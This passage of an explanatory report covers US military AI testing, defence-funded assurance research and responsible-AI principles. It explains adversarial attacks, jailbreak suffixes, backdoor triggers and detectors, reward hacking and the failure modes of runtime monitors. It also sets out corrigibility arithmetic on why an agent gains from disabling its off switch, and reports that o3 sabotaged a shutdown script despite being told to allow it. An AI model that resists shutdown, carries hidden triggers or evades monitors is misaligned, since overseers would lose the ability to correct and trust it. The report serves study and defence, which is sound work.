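Testers can use simulation to address the shortage of trials. A computer can run 300,000 missions without using up any drones, including missions too dangerous to fly. Testers can also mix the real and the artificial, for instance by flying a real drone over an empty range while its software receives images of simulated trucks. The 3/n rule still works in a simulator, but it bounds the failure rate in the simulated world. If real fog blurs a truck's outline in a way the simulator omits, 300,000 missions without a failure may be no better than a few hundred. The Department of Defense requires testers to verify and validate a simulation before relying on it, and to estimate how uncertain its results are. This takes real measurements from the conditions being simulated, which are scarcest for the rare and dangerous conditions where simulation would help most.

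Another remedy is to withhold some of the test data, because developers who know the test pictures can tune a model to do well on them, deliberately or not. The Department of Defense therefore requires an independent set of test data that the developers never receive. It must share no examples with the data they used, and it must include unfamiliar cases as well as typical ones. This guards well against a model that has in effect memorised the answers, but not against cases missing from both the developers' and the testers' data. If neither set includes trucks under camouflage nets, the model can score perfectly and still fail at the front. Testers also have to keep adding to the hidden data, because developers learn a little more about it each time they submit a new version and see its score.

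A runtime monitor checks a learned model during the mission instead of before it. Engineers pair the model with a simpler, more dependable backup, and the monitor switches between them. In the truck drone, the monitor might check whether the camera image resembles anything in the training data, and whether the model's answer changes when the image changes slightly. If the image is unfamiliar or the answer is unstable, the monitor blocks the attack and the backup software flies the drone home.

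Monitors are most convincing where engineers can state the limit exactly. Checking that a drone stays inside a ten-kilometre square takes a position fix and a few lines of code, which engineers can test thoroughly. This kind of check fits the directive's requirement that weapons stay within the time and area limits their commander sets. Checking that a vehicle is a truck and not a tractor is much harder, because a monitor that could do it reliably could replace the original model. The Department of Defense calls defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time "a significant challenge".

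The benefit of a monitor also depends on the assumption Butler and Finelli distrusted, that failures are independent. Suppose the model picks the wrong vehicle in one attack in 100, and the monitor misses one mistake in 100. If their failures are unrelated, one attack in 10,000 goes wrong. If the fog that confuses the model also confuses the monitor, the figure could stay close to one in 100. The Department of Defense adds that a monitor can fail in its own ways, such as switching to the backup too late, and that a human backup may be tired or inattentive. A weapon may also have no safe state to fall back on. A drone can fly home, but a missile-defence system that stops firing during an attack leaves the people it protects exposed.

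No single method is enough, so engineers can combine the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe and fit for a particular use. It starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. For the radar-hunting munition described earlier, the top claim might be that it will not attack civilian radars. Three narrower claims would sit below that. Tests on withheld data would support the claim that the model can tell military radars from weather radars. Inspection of the planning rules would support the claim that planners will keep airports out of the patrol area, and flight trials would support the claim that a monitor will stop the munition from leaving that area.

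The engineers also list "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong. For example, an airport may have installed a new type of weather radar since the model was trained, or the enemy may have jammed the munition's navigation so that it misjudges where the boundary is. The list helps reviewers see which claims have little support. It also helps after retraining, because engineers can trace which claims relied on the old model and repeat only the tests for those claims.

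An assurance case creates no new evidence, however. It takes a lot of work to write and maintain, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that it is difficult to judge overall confidence in a case that rests on uncertain or subjective judgements. For example, there is no accepted formula for combining 300 trials without a failure, which support one claim, and an expert's opinion, which supports another, into a single probability. A defeater (a reason to doubt the argument) is harder to spot when it is missing from the case than when it is weak, and a developer who wants approval has little incentive to look for missing ones. The method therefore works best when the reviewers are independent and have enough time and expertise to challenge the argument.

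### Current US guidance

The Pentagon issued its operational test manual for AI in December 2024 and the two developmental guidebooks in 2025. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what programmes must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it.

In the manual, the Department of Defense requires programme managers to give testers the training data and the model's technical details, which should reduce the problem of separate organisations. Tests of how well a system survives attack must include data poisoning and attempts to deceive the model. Testers must also evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do and recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm.

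Testing continues after troops receive the system. Each programme needs a plan for detecting changes in the design or surroundings that call for new tests, and testers must help make it possible to return to an earlier version if a new one causes problems. Continued testing is a reasonable response to the limits of advance testing because real use provides far more trials than any range, but the first sign of a rare error may be an unintended engagement.

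The manual concentrates on supervised learning, which means training on examples with known answers. The Department of Defense is leaving generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, out of the manual until test procedures for them mature. Programmes that use them still have to meet the general testing rules, but those rules contain no methods designed for such models.

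The Department of Defense lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the applications of reinforcement learning. In the same guidebook, it tells developmental testers to look for "reward hacking", in which a model earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Of the faults that the Pentagon asks testers to find, this is the closest to misalignment, and it arises from reinforcement learning, which the operational manual leaves out.

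## 2012 to 2026: The assurance research that defence agencies paid for

Testers cannot run enough trials to rule out rare errors, so since 2012 two American agencies have paid researchers to find other kinds of evidence. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds risky research for the Pentagon, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does so for the intelligence agencies. Both mainly hire universities and companies for a few years at a time and then hand the results to potential users.

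### Proving that software is secure

DARPA started High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) in 2012 in response to the threat of hacking rather than concerns about AI. Military vehicles ran on off-the-shelf software, and an attacker who broke into one piece of it could often reach the rest. DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study of the programme, recounts that Boeing's engineers thought their Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, was immune to cyberattack. A red team, hired by DARPA to attack the programme's vehicles, soon broke into the helicopter's computers and took over the flight controls.

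The defenders turned to formal methods. They wrote software whose properties they could prove, and had a computer check the proofs. A proof covers every possible input, including those nobody has tested. If engineers prove that nothing in the camera software can alter the flight controls, they don't need clean trials to support that claim. But they must have proved the right statement, and the hardware must behave as they assumed.

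The researchers first rewrote about 80,000 of a hobbyist quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code and divided its main computer into sealed partitions. They then did the same kind of work on the helicopter, using seL4, a small operating-system core that Australian researchers had proved correct in 2009, to keep the partitions separate. The red team had six weeks to break into the new version and failed. DARPA then gave the red team access to the camera's partition, but they could not get out of it. The red team failed again when the helicopter was in flight with two test pilots aboard.

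The quadcopter also helped the knowledge to spread. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that any researcher could work on the open-source quadcopter, while only Boeing's engineers had access to the helicopter, so researchers developed tools on the quadcopter and Boeing applied them to the helicopter. One HACMS project, which included Boeing, the developers of seL4 and others, had US$18 million for four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*.

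DARPA has since made the tools public and used them on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. In PROVERS, a later programme, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its software for coordinating several drones in a simulated surveillance mission, with seL4 running underneath. Collins did not have to change the drone software, because seL4 controlled everything that went in or out of it, and this is much more practical than rewriting 80,000 lines of code.

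But the proofs cover only the isolation between partitions, not how the software inside each one behaves. The attackers in the camera partition could not fly the helicopter, but they still controlled the camera. A learned model in the same partition could repeatedly mistake tractors for trucks, and the proofs would still hold.

### Explaining and checking learned models

DARPA also funded research on how learned models could explain their outputs to users. The idea dates from 2015 and the programme ran from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). A model might flag a vehicle as a missile launcher without giving an analyst any reason to believe it. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) listed questions such a user would want to ask, including "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" Some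 teams built models that were easier to explain or designed displays for the explanations, and others studied the psychology of explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha say the aim was for users to trust the systems "appropriately", so an explanation that made people trust a bad model would count as a failure.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ACM SIGCHI's outline of a 2019 keynote on the programme, lists heat maps as one technique for explaining a model's answer. A heat map colours the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. A simple version calculates, for each pixel, how much the score for "missile launcher" would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. If the map highlights the road but not the vehicle, the analyst has reason to doubt the label.

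Network dissection is a way to find out what a model's internal units detect. Researchers show the model thousands of pictures in which people have outlined objects and parts, and record where each unit becomes active. They then divide the overlap between the active and outlined areas by the total area that the two cover. If a unit is active over 100 pixels, wheels occupy 140 pixels, and 60 pixels are in both, the score is 60/(100 + 140 − 60), or one third. A unit that scores well on wheels across many pictures is probably a wheel detector.

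An explanation of a model's output can be convincing but wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues ruined a model by replacing many of its learned numbers with random ones, and found that some popular heat-map methods still drew almost the same picture. Those maps reflected the outlines in the photograph more than the model's reasons. Five years after XAI ended, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the research agenda for a new programme, says that many methods still give only correlations and that automated ones risk producing "fluent but unfaithful narratives".

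DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, announced in 2017, tried to combine proof with machine learning. The learned parts of a military vehicle could meet conditions that its engineers had never tested, so the programme planned to keep assessing the vehicle while it operated instead of certifying it once. Boeing supplied one test case, a network that estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft has drifted from the centre of the runway. That distance is a number, so engineers could set an exact limit for a monitor to check.

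Some researchers in the programme also tried to prove statements about the networks themselves. DARPA helped fund Marabou (2019), a tool from Guy Katz and colleagues. It takes a network and a statement, such as "if another aircraft is close and straight ahead, never advise flying straight on", and either proves the statement or finds an input that violates it. Its predecessor, Reluplex, had done this in 2017 for experimental collision-avoidance networks with 300 internal units each. Each unit is either on or off, so there are up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. The tools are useful because they can rule out huge groups of combinations at once.

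### Inputs designed to deceive

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme ran from about 2020 to 2024, and the Pentagon asked for $10 million for its final year. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, explained the programme by describing a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

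The usual defence is adversarial training. Let x be a picture, y its correct label, and δ a change that an attacker makes to the picture. The attacker wants the δ that produces the largest error but stays within some limit ε, so that people don't notice it. Developers therefore look for the model settings θ that do best against the worst permitted change:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of error(θ, x + δ, y) ]

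A computer alters each training picture to fool the model, corrects the model's mistake and repeats this many thousands of times. This makes the model robust against the kind of change the developers allowed. But a model that withstands faint noise across the whole picture may still fail when someone adds a bright sticker, which changes a few pixels a lot. DARPA's *GARD* identifies this as the main weakness of existing defences, which worked only against particular attacks. The agency wanted defences that worked against broad categories of attack.

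Turek called the resulting defences "state-of-the-art", which compares them with other defences but gives no failure rate. Researchers from IBM, Google, MITRE and elsewhere also produced tools that anyone can download: a virtual testbed, a toolbox of attacks and defences, a set of photographs containing adversarial stickers, and a collection of common defences to practise attacking. DefenseScoop reported that DARPA also gave tools to the Pentagon's AI office, which can adapt them for military use.

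GARD's researchers mostly worked with data they controlled. DARPA's *SABER* notes that nobody had demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, so the risk to AI already on the battlefield was largely unknown. SABER is a programme to build a red team that attacks military AI in realistic conditions and serves as a model for others. Its manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that researchers had not fully explored how an enemy might combine attacks on AI with other methods. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported that the programme would last about two years, mostly spent building the team and its tools and carrying out assessments. DARPA is thus paying for a team to act as the adaptive enemy that the 2012 directive already required testers to consider.

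### Hidden backdoors

IARPA's TrojAI programme dealt with sabotage during training. Many organisations use models that somebody else trained, and a saboteur can plant a backdoor, or trojan, which makes the model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but classifies anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. Testing the model on withheld data offers little protection, because the testers don't know which patch to include.

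*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes its history. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started work in 2020, and extended it in 2022 to cover removing backdoors as well as finding them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained hundreds of models, some clean and some poisoned, and kept the test models secret. Research teams submitted software to tell the clean models from the poisoned ones, and anyone could enter through a public leaderboard. The contests began with image classifiers in 2020 and reached large language models in 2024.

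The teams settled on two methods. The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model, without running it. It is fast, but it has to be trained on examples of clean and poisoned models, and it works less well on large models, where the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect.

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour. For an image model, a computer searches for the smallest patch that would make the model give one particular answer to almost any picture. If most answers require a patch covering half the picture, but a tiny one is enough to produce "civilian", the model probably has a backdoor. This was arguably the most successful method in the contests, but it takes a lot of computing. Text makes the search harder because words can't be adjusted gradually, as pixels can. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word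 pieces, there are more than 10^22 possible triggers of just five pieces.

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, working under a Department of Defense contract, tested the detectors on models whose backdoors often failed to trigger. The contest had used backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, but an attacker who gets many chances could use a less reliable one. The change made little difference with older, smaller language models, but with large language models, some detectors that had been perfect did little better than guessing.

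The institute also tested probes, which read a model's internal activity (a long list of numbers) while it runs. The researchers averaged the activity for prompts that set off the backdoor, and did the same for prompts that did not. They subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction, w. For a new prompt with activity h, they calculated w·h, and a high value suggested that the backdoor was about to activate. In the scores below, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

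| Method and test | Score |
|---|---|
| Four best detectors, language models with reliable backdoors | 1.0 |
| Same detectors, 12 language models with less reliable backdoors | about 0.5 at worst |
| Probes, when training put the bad response straight after the trigger | 0.998 on average |
| Probes, when training put it anywhere after the trigger | 0.865 on average |

The probes usually worked from about the fourth layer of the model onwards, well before it produced its answer. But the researchers could build them only because they already had the trigger and could collect examples of the backdoor firing, whereas a buyer who suspects a backdoor has neither the trigger nor the examples.

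An experiment that did not depend on such labels was less successful. It used sparse autoencoders, which break up a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. The hope is that each feature will correspond to an idea. The researchers trained the autoencoders on a small model whose backdoor responded to the word "playfully". They found features that seemed to stand for quantity, past time and music, but none they could attribute to the backdoor. The features changed about as much with the harmless word "talkative" as with "playfully".

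Reese and colleagues say that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be sure it is gone, and that large language models make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They also found "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a clean model learned by itself, such as associating cows with grass. These cause false alarms, but they also mean that some tools for finding sabotage can find accidental flaws. TrojAI did not cover reasoning models, AI agents (which carry out long tasks by themselves) or models with more than seven billion parameters (learned numbers). Frontier models are much larger, so the programme did not cover the systems most relevant to catastrophic misalignment.

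### Guarantees, and a programme for frontier models

DARPA next looked for a theory of when a test result can be trusted. When it invited bids for AI Quantified (AIQ), it wrote that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can do, and when and why they do it, "do not currently exist". According to DARPA's *AIQ*, ordinary tests are open to doubt because a model that answers a question correctly may answer a reworded version differently.

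With a theory, one trial could cover a whole region of inputs instead of a single point. Suppose mathematicians prove that a model's score never changes by more than 2 when its input changes by one unit. If the model gets a test picture right by a margin of 6, it must also be right about every picture less than three units away. For large networks, the limits mathematicians can prove are usually so loose that the regions are tiny, and it is unclear how to measure the distance between two wordings of a question.

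In a 2026 conference talk about the programme's first year, its manager, Patrick Shafto, still described the field as having "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, he promised avenues towards guarantees, not finished guarantees. In *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract to build the software for testing the programme's theories and to run the tests.

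AI Forge comes closest to alignment research. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told DARPA to launch a programme on interpretability, control and robustness with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In January 2026 the agencies met eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence organisations. DARPA then published 15 research challenges, worded in terms that alignment researchers use.

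One challenge is to build models that detect when they can't handle a situation and stop to ask a person. It addresses "goal misgeneralization", in which what a model learned in training fails catastrophically in a new situation. In another, DARPA tells researchers to design sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can do) on the assumption that the AI agent inside may have goals that "diverge from operator intent". A challenge on evaluation is to design tests for deception and rare catastrophic failures, including for agents that recognise a test and behave differently in it. NSF says the work on control should lay the groundwork for keeping human control over "future, more capable AI systems".

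Other parts of the agenda follow military priorities. One challenge is to secure models that keep learning in the field, and DARPA holds that the operational benefits of such learning outweigh the risks. These models remain hard to test even when their training data are secure.

University teams can get $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects of up to a year, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), a letter from the programme's manager, Matthew Marge, that readers shared on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers. The teams also get access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power, which few universities can afford. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, an undated page on the website for participants, lists 129 institutions but no active projects or published results. For the second round of challenges, GovSignals lists assurance as a fourth area,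 along with the new problem of keeping control of AI that does research and development by itself.

### What alignment researchers took up

A paper's list of funders and the later work that uses it can show whether any of this reached people working on misalignment. The clearest case is research on deceptive inputs. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues, describes an automated search for strings of near-gibberish that, when added to a harmful request, made a chatbot comply. The researchers found the strings using small public models, and many also worked on commercial chatbots. The paper acknowledges funding from DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Research Office and the NSF, and computing power from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk.

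The method became a standard way to test whether a model's safety training holds up, and it grew directly out of the search for stickers that fool image classifiers. It bears more on misuse than on misalignment, since the harmful goal comes from the user. But it also showed that a model that behaves well in ordinary tests can still be capable of behaving badly, which matters for both. The DARPA money may not have come from GARD, so this is evidence for the effect of defence funding in general rather than of that programme.

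Defence funding has a weaker and less direct link to interpretability. David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published network dissection in 2017. They thanked a Pentagon fellowship funded through the Office of Naval Research, along with the NSF, Google, Amazon and others. Bau later turned to language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which he wrote with Kevin Meng and colleagues, traced where a model stores a fact and changed that fact. An alignment grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy supported the work. Network dissection needs pictures with outlined parts, so it doesn't work directly on language models. The aim of finding out what each piece of a network represents carried over to the later work, as did the people who had learned to pursue it.

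Much of the knowledge about backdoors travelled in the opposite direction, from research on language models to TrojAI. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, as a stand-in for a model that hides a bad goal until it is no longer being tested. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against attacks sometimes taught the model to hide it better. Reese and colleagues discuss these findings at length as a warning for defenders. Work on interpreting language models also produced the sparse autoencoders that the TrojAI researchers tried and the evidence that simple probes can detect harmful behaviour.

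TrojAI is still useful to alignment researchers. Planted backdoors are one of the few kinds of hidden misbehaviour for which somebody knows which models are affected, so researchers can test detectors on NIST's collections of clean and poisoned models. *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, a separate academic competition, had one track for finding backdoors and another for building ones that evade detection. Reese and colleagues say that researchers around the world used the TrojAI data, though the team had hoped for more involvement from outside the programme.

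Formal verification of neural networks has not carried over to frontier models. Tools like Marabou work less well as networks grow, and frontier models are many millions of times larger than the collision-avoidance networks. There is also no formal statement of what it means for a general-purpose model to pursue the goals its developers intended, whereas engineers could write down what a collision-avoidance system must never advise. Unlimited computing power would not solve this second problem. The HACMS approach has better prospects, because it never required a proof about the untrusted software. An AI agent could run in a partition like the one for the helicopter's camera, and DARPA is seeking roughly this in its challenge on sandboxes. The proof could guarantee limits on which files and machines the agent could reach, but not on what it might persuade a person outside to do.

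### How much money, and whether it mattered

Assurance has been a small part of the spending on AI. *The 3 major security threats to AI* (Strout, 2019) reported an estimate by Jason Matheny, founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that less than 1% of the money going into AI development addressed AI's security weaknesses. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev et al., 2021), from the same centre, examined US military research budgets and found the word "trust" in the descriptions of only 18 of 789 research items related to autonomy and 11 of 287 related to AI.

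Both figures are old, and counting a word is a crude measure. A project like HACMS could be entirely about assurance without mentioning trust, and one that mentions trust may be meant only to make operators less wary. More recent totals do not establish the share either. DARPA said in 2024, according to DefenseScoop, that it had invested more than $2 billion in its AI Next campaign since 2018 and that about 70% of its programmes involved AI, machine learning or autonomy. In the 2025 budget, the president requested another $310 million for "trustworthy" AI at the agency, a label that can cover making AI more capable as well as checking it. GARD's last $10 million would be about 3% of that sum.

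Even a complete list of defence-funded papers could not show what would have happened without the money. In *Frontier AI for National Security*, Marge (2026) argues that companies optimise for speed and usefulness and that "the market will not solve this organically". Marge runs the programme that this argument justifies, but the argument is plausible for some of the work. No company had an obvious reason to train hundreds of sabotaged models for other people to examine, or to let hackers attack a helicopter for six weeks. The argument is weaker for research on what language models have learned and whether they hide it, because Anthropic and other companies were already funding that research before AI Forge existed.

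The dates also suggest that the programmes did not produce the original ideas. Researchers had proved seL4 correct three years before HACMS began. Network dissection appeared just as XAI was starting, too early for the programme to have paid for much of it. IBM released its toolbox of attacks and defences in 2018, before GARD. Other researchers had described backdoors in neural networks in 2017, before IARPA announced TrojAI. In all four cases the defence agency paid to enlarge an existing idea, test it or build it into something. Earlier military grants may have helped produce some of the ideas, as the Navy's money did for network dissection.

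Better evidence would come from what researchers did after DARPA or IARPA narrowly rejected their proposals. If they found other money and did the same work within a year or two, the programmes mostly changed who paid for it, whereas a move to other subjects would mean the programmes funded work that would not otherwise have been done. But neither agency publishes the proposals it rejects.

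## 2019 to 2024: Principles for responsible military AI in the United States, NATO and elsewhere

While DARPA and IARPA were paying for research, governments began to set out principles for military AI. In the United States, this followed a 2018 protest by several thousand Google employees against the company's part in Project Maven, which used AI to find objects in drone video. Google did not renew the contract. The Pentagon needed engineers like these, and it asked the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel chaired by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, to propose ethical principles. The board approved its proposal in October 2019 after 15 months of consultation.

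Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted a revised version on 21 February 2020. Under its five principles, military AI should be responsible (people answer for it), equitable (developers work against unintended bias), traceable (staff can understand and audit how developers built it), reliable and governable. The Department of Defense repeats all five in the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which makes them part of the rules for weapons.

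### Reliable, within defined uses

To count as reliable, an AI system must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and testers must check its safety, security and effectiveness "within those defined uses" for as long as it is in service. If the Army defines a drone's use as finding trucks in clear daylight, testers need only test it in those conditions, and a drone that fails in fog still counts as reliable. This is reasonable as long as commanders know the definition and keep to it. It works less well for a general-purpose language model, which people buy partly for tasks they haven't thought of yet.

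The Defense Innovation Board had proposed testing for "robustness", but the Pentagon replaced the word with "effectiveness". A weapon can be effective in most conditions and still perform badly in unusual ones. The White House brought robustness back in NSPM-11, in June 2026.

### Governable and corrigible

A governable AI system performs its intended function and has "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". People must also be able to disengage or deactivate it if it shows unintended behaviour. This covers misalignment without using the word. A brigade could switch off the repair software described earlier, which fixed only the trucks it predicted inspectors would pick. But somebody would have to notice the problem first, and the excellent monthly scores would make that harder.

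The board's version had allowed for "human or automated" deactivation, but the Pentagon dropped that phrase. Automated deactivation matters because an enemy who jams a drone's radio link also blocks any order to stop. The directive's limits on time and area partly address this problem, since a drone can stop at a set time without a radio link.

Alignment researchers have a stricter idea called corrigibility, which means that an AI accepts correction and shutdown. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues, lists four requirements. The AI must tolerate, and preferably help with, its operators' attempts to change it or turn it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate them. If the off switch breaks, the AI should repair it or at least tell them. It must also preserve their control when it modifies itself or creates other programs.

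This is hard because an ordinary goal gives a system a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose a planning agent gets a value V for finishing its task and nothing if its operators switch it off, which they will do with probability p. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect (1 − p)V. If it disables the switch and loses c in doing so, it gets V − c, which is better whenever pV is greater than c. With a task worth 100, a 10% chance of shutdown and a loss of 1, the agent expects 90 if it leaves the switch alone and 99 if it disables it. Even an agent with no fear of death would have this reason to disable the switch, as long as it understood that being switched off would stop it from finishing its task.

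Designers could give the agent a value S for being switched off, so that it expects (1 − p)V + pS if it leaves the switch alone. If S is much smaller than V, the agent still has a reason to prevent a shutdown. If S is larger, it has a reason to cause one, perhaps by misbehaving. If the two are equal, it has no reason to do either. Soares and colleagues found that this isn't enough, because an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the switch working or to make sure the programs it creates have one.

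*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a more hopeful approach, making the machine unsure what people want. Suppose the machine estimates a 60% chance that an action is worth +10 to its operator and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth +2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine waits for an operator who knows the right answer, the operator allows the action only when it is worth +10. Waiting is then worth +6 on average, so the machine does best to leave the operator in charge. If the operator makes the wrong choice with probability e, the average falls to 6 − 10e, which is worse than acting at once when e is above 40%. The benefit of waiting also disappears if the machine becomes certain, even mistakenly, that it knows what the operator wants.

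The Pentagon's principle calls for governable systems, which people can switch off, but not for corrigible ones, which do not work against people who try to do so. The difference hardly matters for a drone that recognises trucks, because its software has no representation of an off switch. It matters a lot for an AI agent that can read its own settings and run commands, because the agent may be able to disable the switch.

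In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave language models maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down the computer partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, although Palisade had instructed it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths. Ambiguous instructions therefore seem a better explanation than a desire to survive. This only partly reassures a military operator, since orders in war are often ambiguous.

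In NSPM-11, the White House requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This prevents a supplier from turning off troops' software in the middle of a battle. But the developer of a frontier model may be the first to notice that something is wrong with it, and would need permission to fix it.

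### A plan with 64 lines of effort

The five principles contain no instructions for programme managers. In June 2022 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which divides the work of applying them into 64 tasks, called "lines of effort", and names offices to carry them out. The tasks fall under six headings: governance, troops' trust, product development and purchasing, requirements, cooperation with outsiders, and the workforce.

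The part on trust comes closest to the testing described earlier. It includes training for operators and a testing framework that draws on real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence, and user feedback. Much of the rest is administrative, such as writing guidance and training staff, and the Pentagon could complete all 64 tasks without knowing whether any particular weapon had become more reliable. One product was a voluntary toolkit that CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, published in November 2023. It takes project teams through questions about risk, from the first idea to monitoring after deployment.

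The 2023 directive gave the pathway more force by requiring senior officials who review an autonomous weapon that contains AI to verify that the weapon is consistent with it. They would struggle to do this from the pathway alone, since it mostly assigns work to offices and does not set specifications for weapons. The directive therefore also requires CDAO and the under secretary for research and engineering to "formulate concrete, testable requirements" for putting the principles and the pathway into practice. The wording suggests that those requirements did not yet exist, nearly three years after Esper adopted the principles.

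### What changed in Directive 3000.09

Hicks approved the new version of the directive on 25 January 2023, ten years after the first. It kept the definition of an autonomous weapon, the two stages of senior review and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on where and how troops use the weapon.

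The revised directive's clearest improvement was to the review procedure. Paul Scharre, who had complained that the old directive did not explain how to get a review, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision supplied "the mechanics to actually execute these review processes". Programme managers now have an office to write to, a flow chart to follow and a working group that can advise them whether a weapon needs a review. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*, Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office responsible for the update, described the group's job as assembling the information needed by senior officials, who still make the decision.

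Several changes made the rules stricter. A weapon must now keep to a geographic area as well as a time limit. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Programme offices must record why a weapon is exempt from review. Before troops receive a reviewed weapon, someone must be monitoring its surroundings and data for changes that could make it fail.

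Other changes loosened them. The 2012 exemption for defensive weapons applied to bases and vehicles with people in them, but the 2023 version also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The old waiver for urgent needs excluded the legal review. The new waiver clause does not exclude it, although a separate section still requires legal reviews.

Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 directive for removing several references to "control". An official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgement. The 2012 directive had called for weapons robust enough that failures would seldom cause an unintended engagement or let "unauthorized parties" take control. The deleted phrase about losing control to unauthorised parties concerned hackers, and the new text still covers interference by such parties. But the 2012 directive also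 mentioned loss of control more broadly, which could have covered a machine that nobody had hijacked. The 2023 version covers that case mainly through the principle that AI should be governable.

Human Rights Watch also noted that in the new directive the Pentagon promises "sufficient confidence" that weapons are robust, whereas in the old one it aimed to "ensure" it. The new phrase is weaker but more accurate, because even a long run of trials without errors cannot rule out a rare one. The real weakness is that the Pentagon attaches no number to "sufficient". Human Rights Watch's third complaint, that a new definition of unintended engagement could leave out unplanned harm to civilians, is less convincing because the definition explicitly includes unacceptable collateral damage.

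Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change", and Human Rights Watch likewise wrote that it did not radically alter the old policy. They disagree about whether the old policy was sound. Horowitz thought it was, while Human Rights Watch wants the United States to prohibit weapons that target people or that work without meaningful human control, and to publish how it uses the reviews. Human Rights Watch also suggests that clearer procedures may speed up the development of autonomous weapons, which is plausible if the old confusion had discouraged developers from pursuing designs that needed a review.

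Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the new procedure works. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson again declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A measure proposed in Congress, summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, would partly address this by requiring the defence secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days and to give its reason and duration.

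### The American texts in 2026

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that on 9 January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and that the order implied it would reassess earlier restraints. On 5 June, in NSPM-11, President Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a yearly review of it. The memorandum does not mention the five principles of 2020. It does include reliability, as well as controllability, which is in substance the same as governability, but none of its four adjectives corresponds to "traceable".

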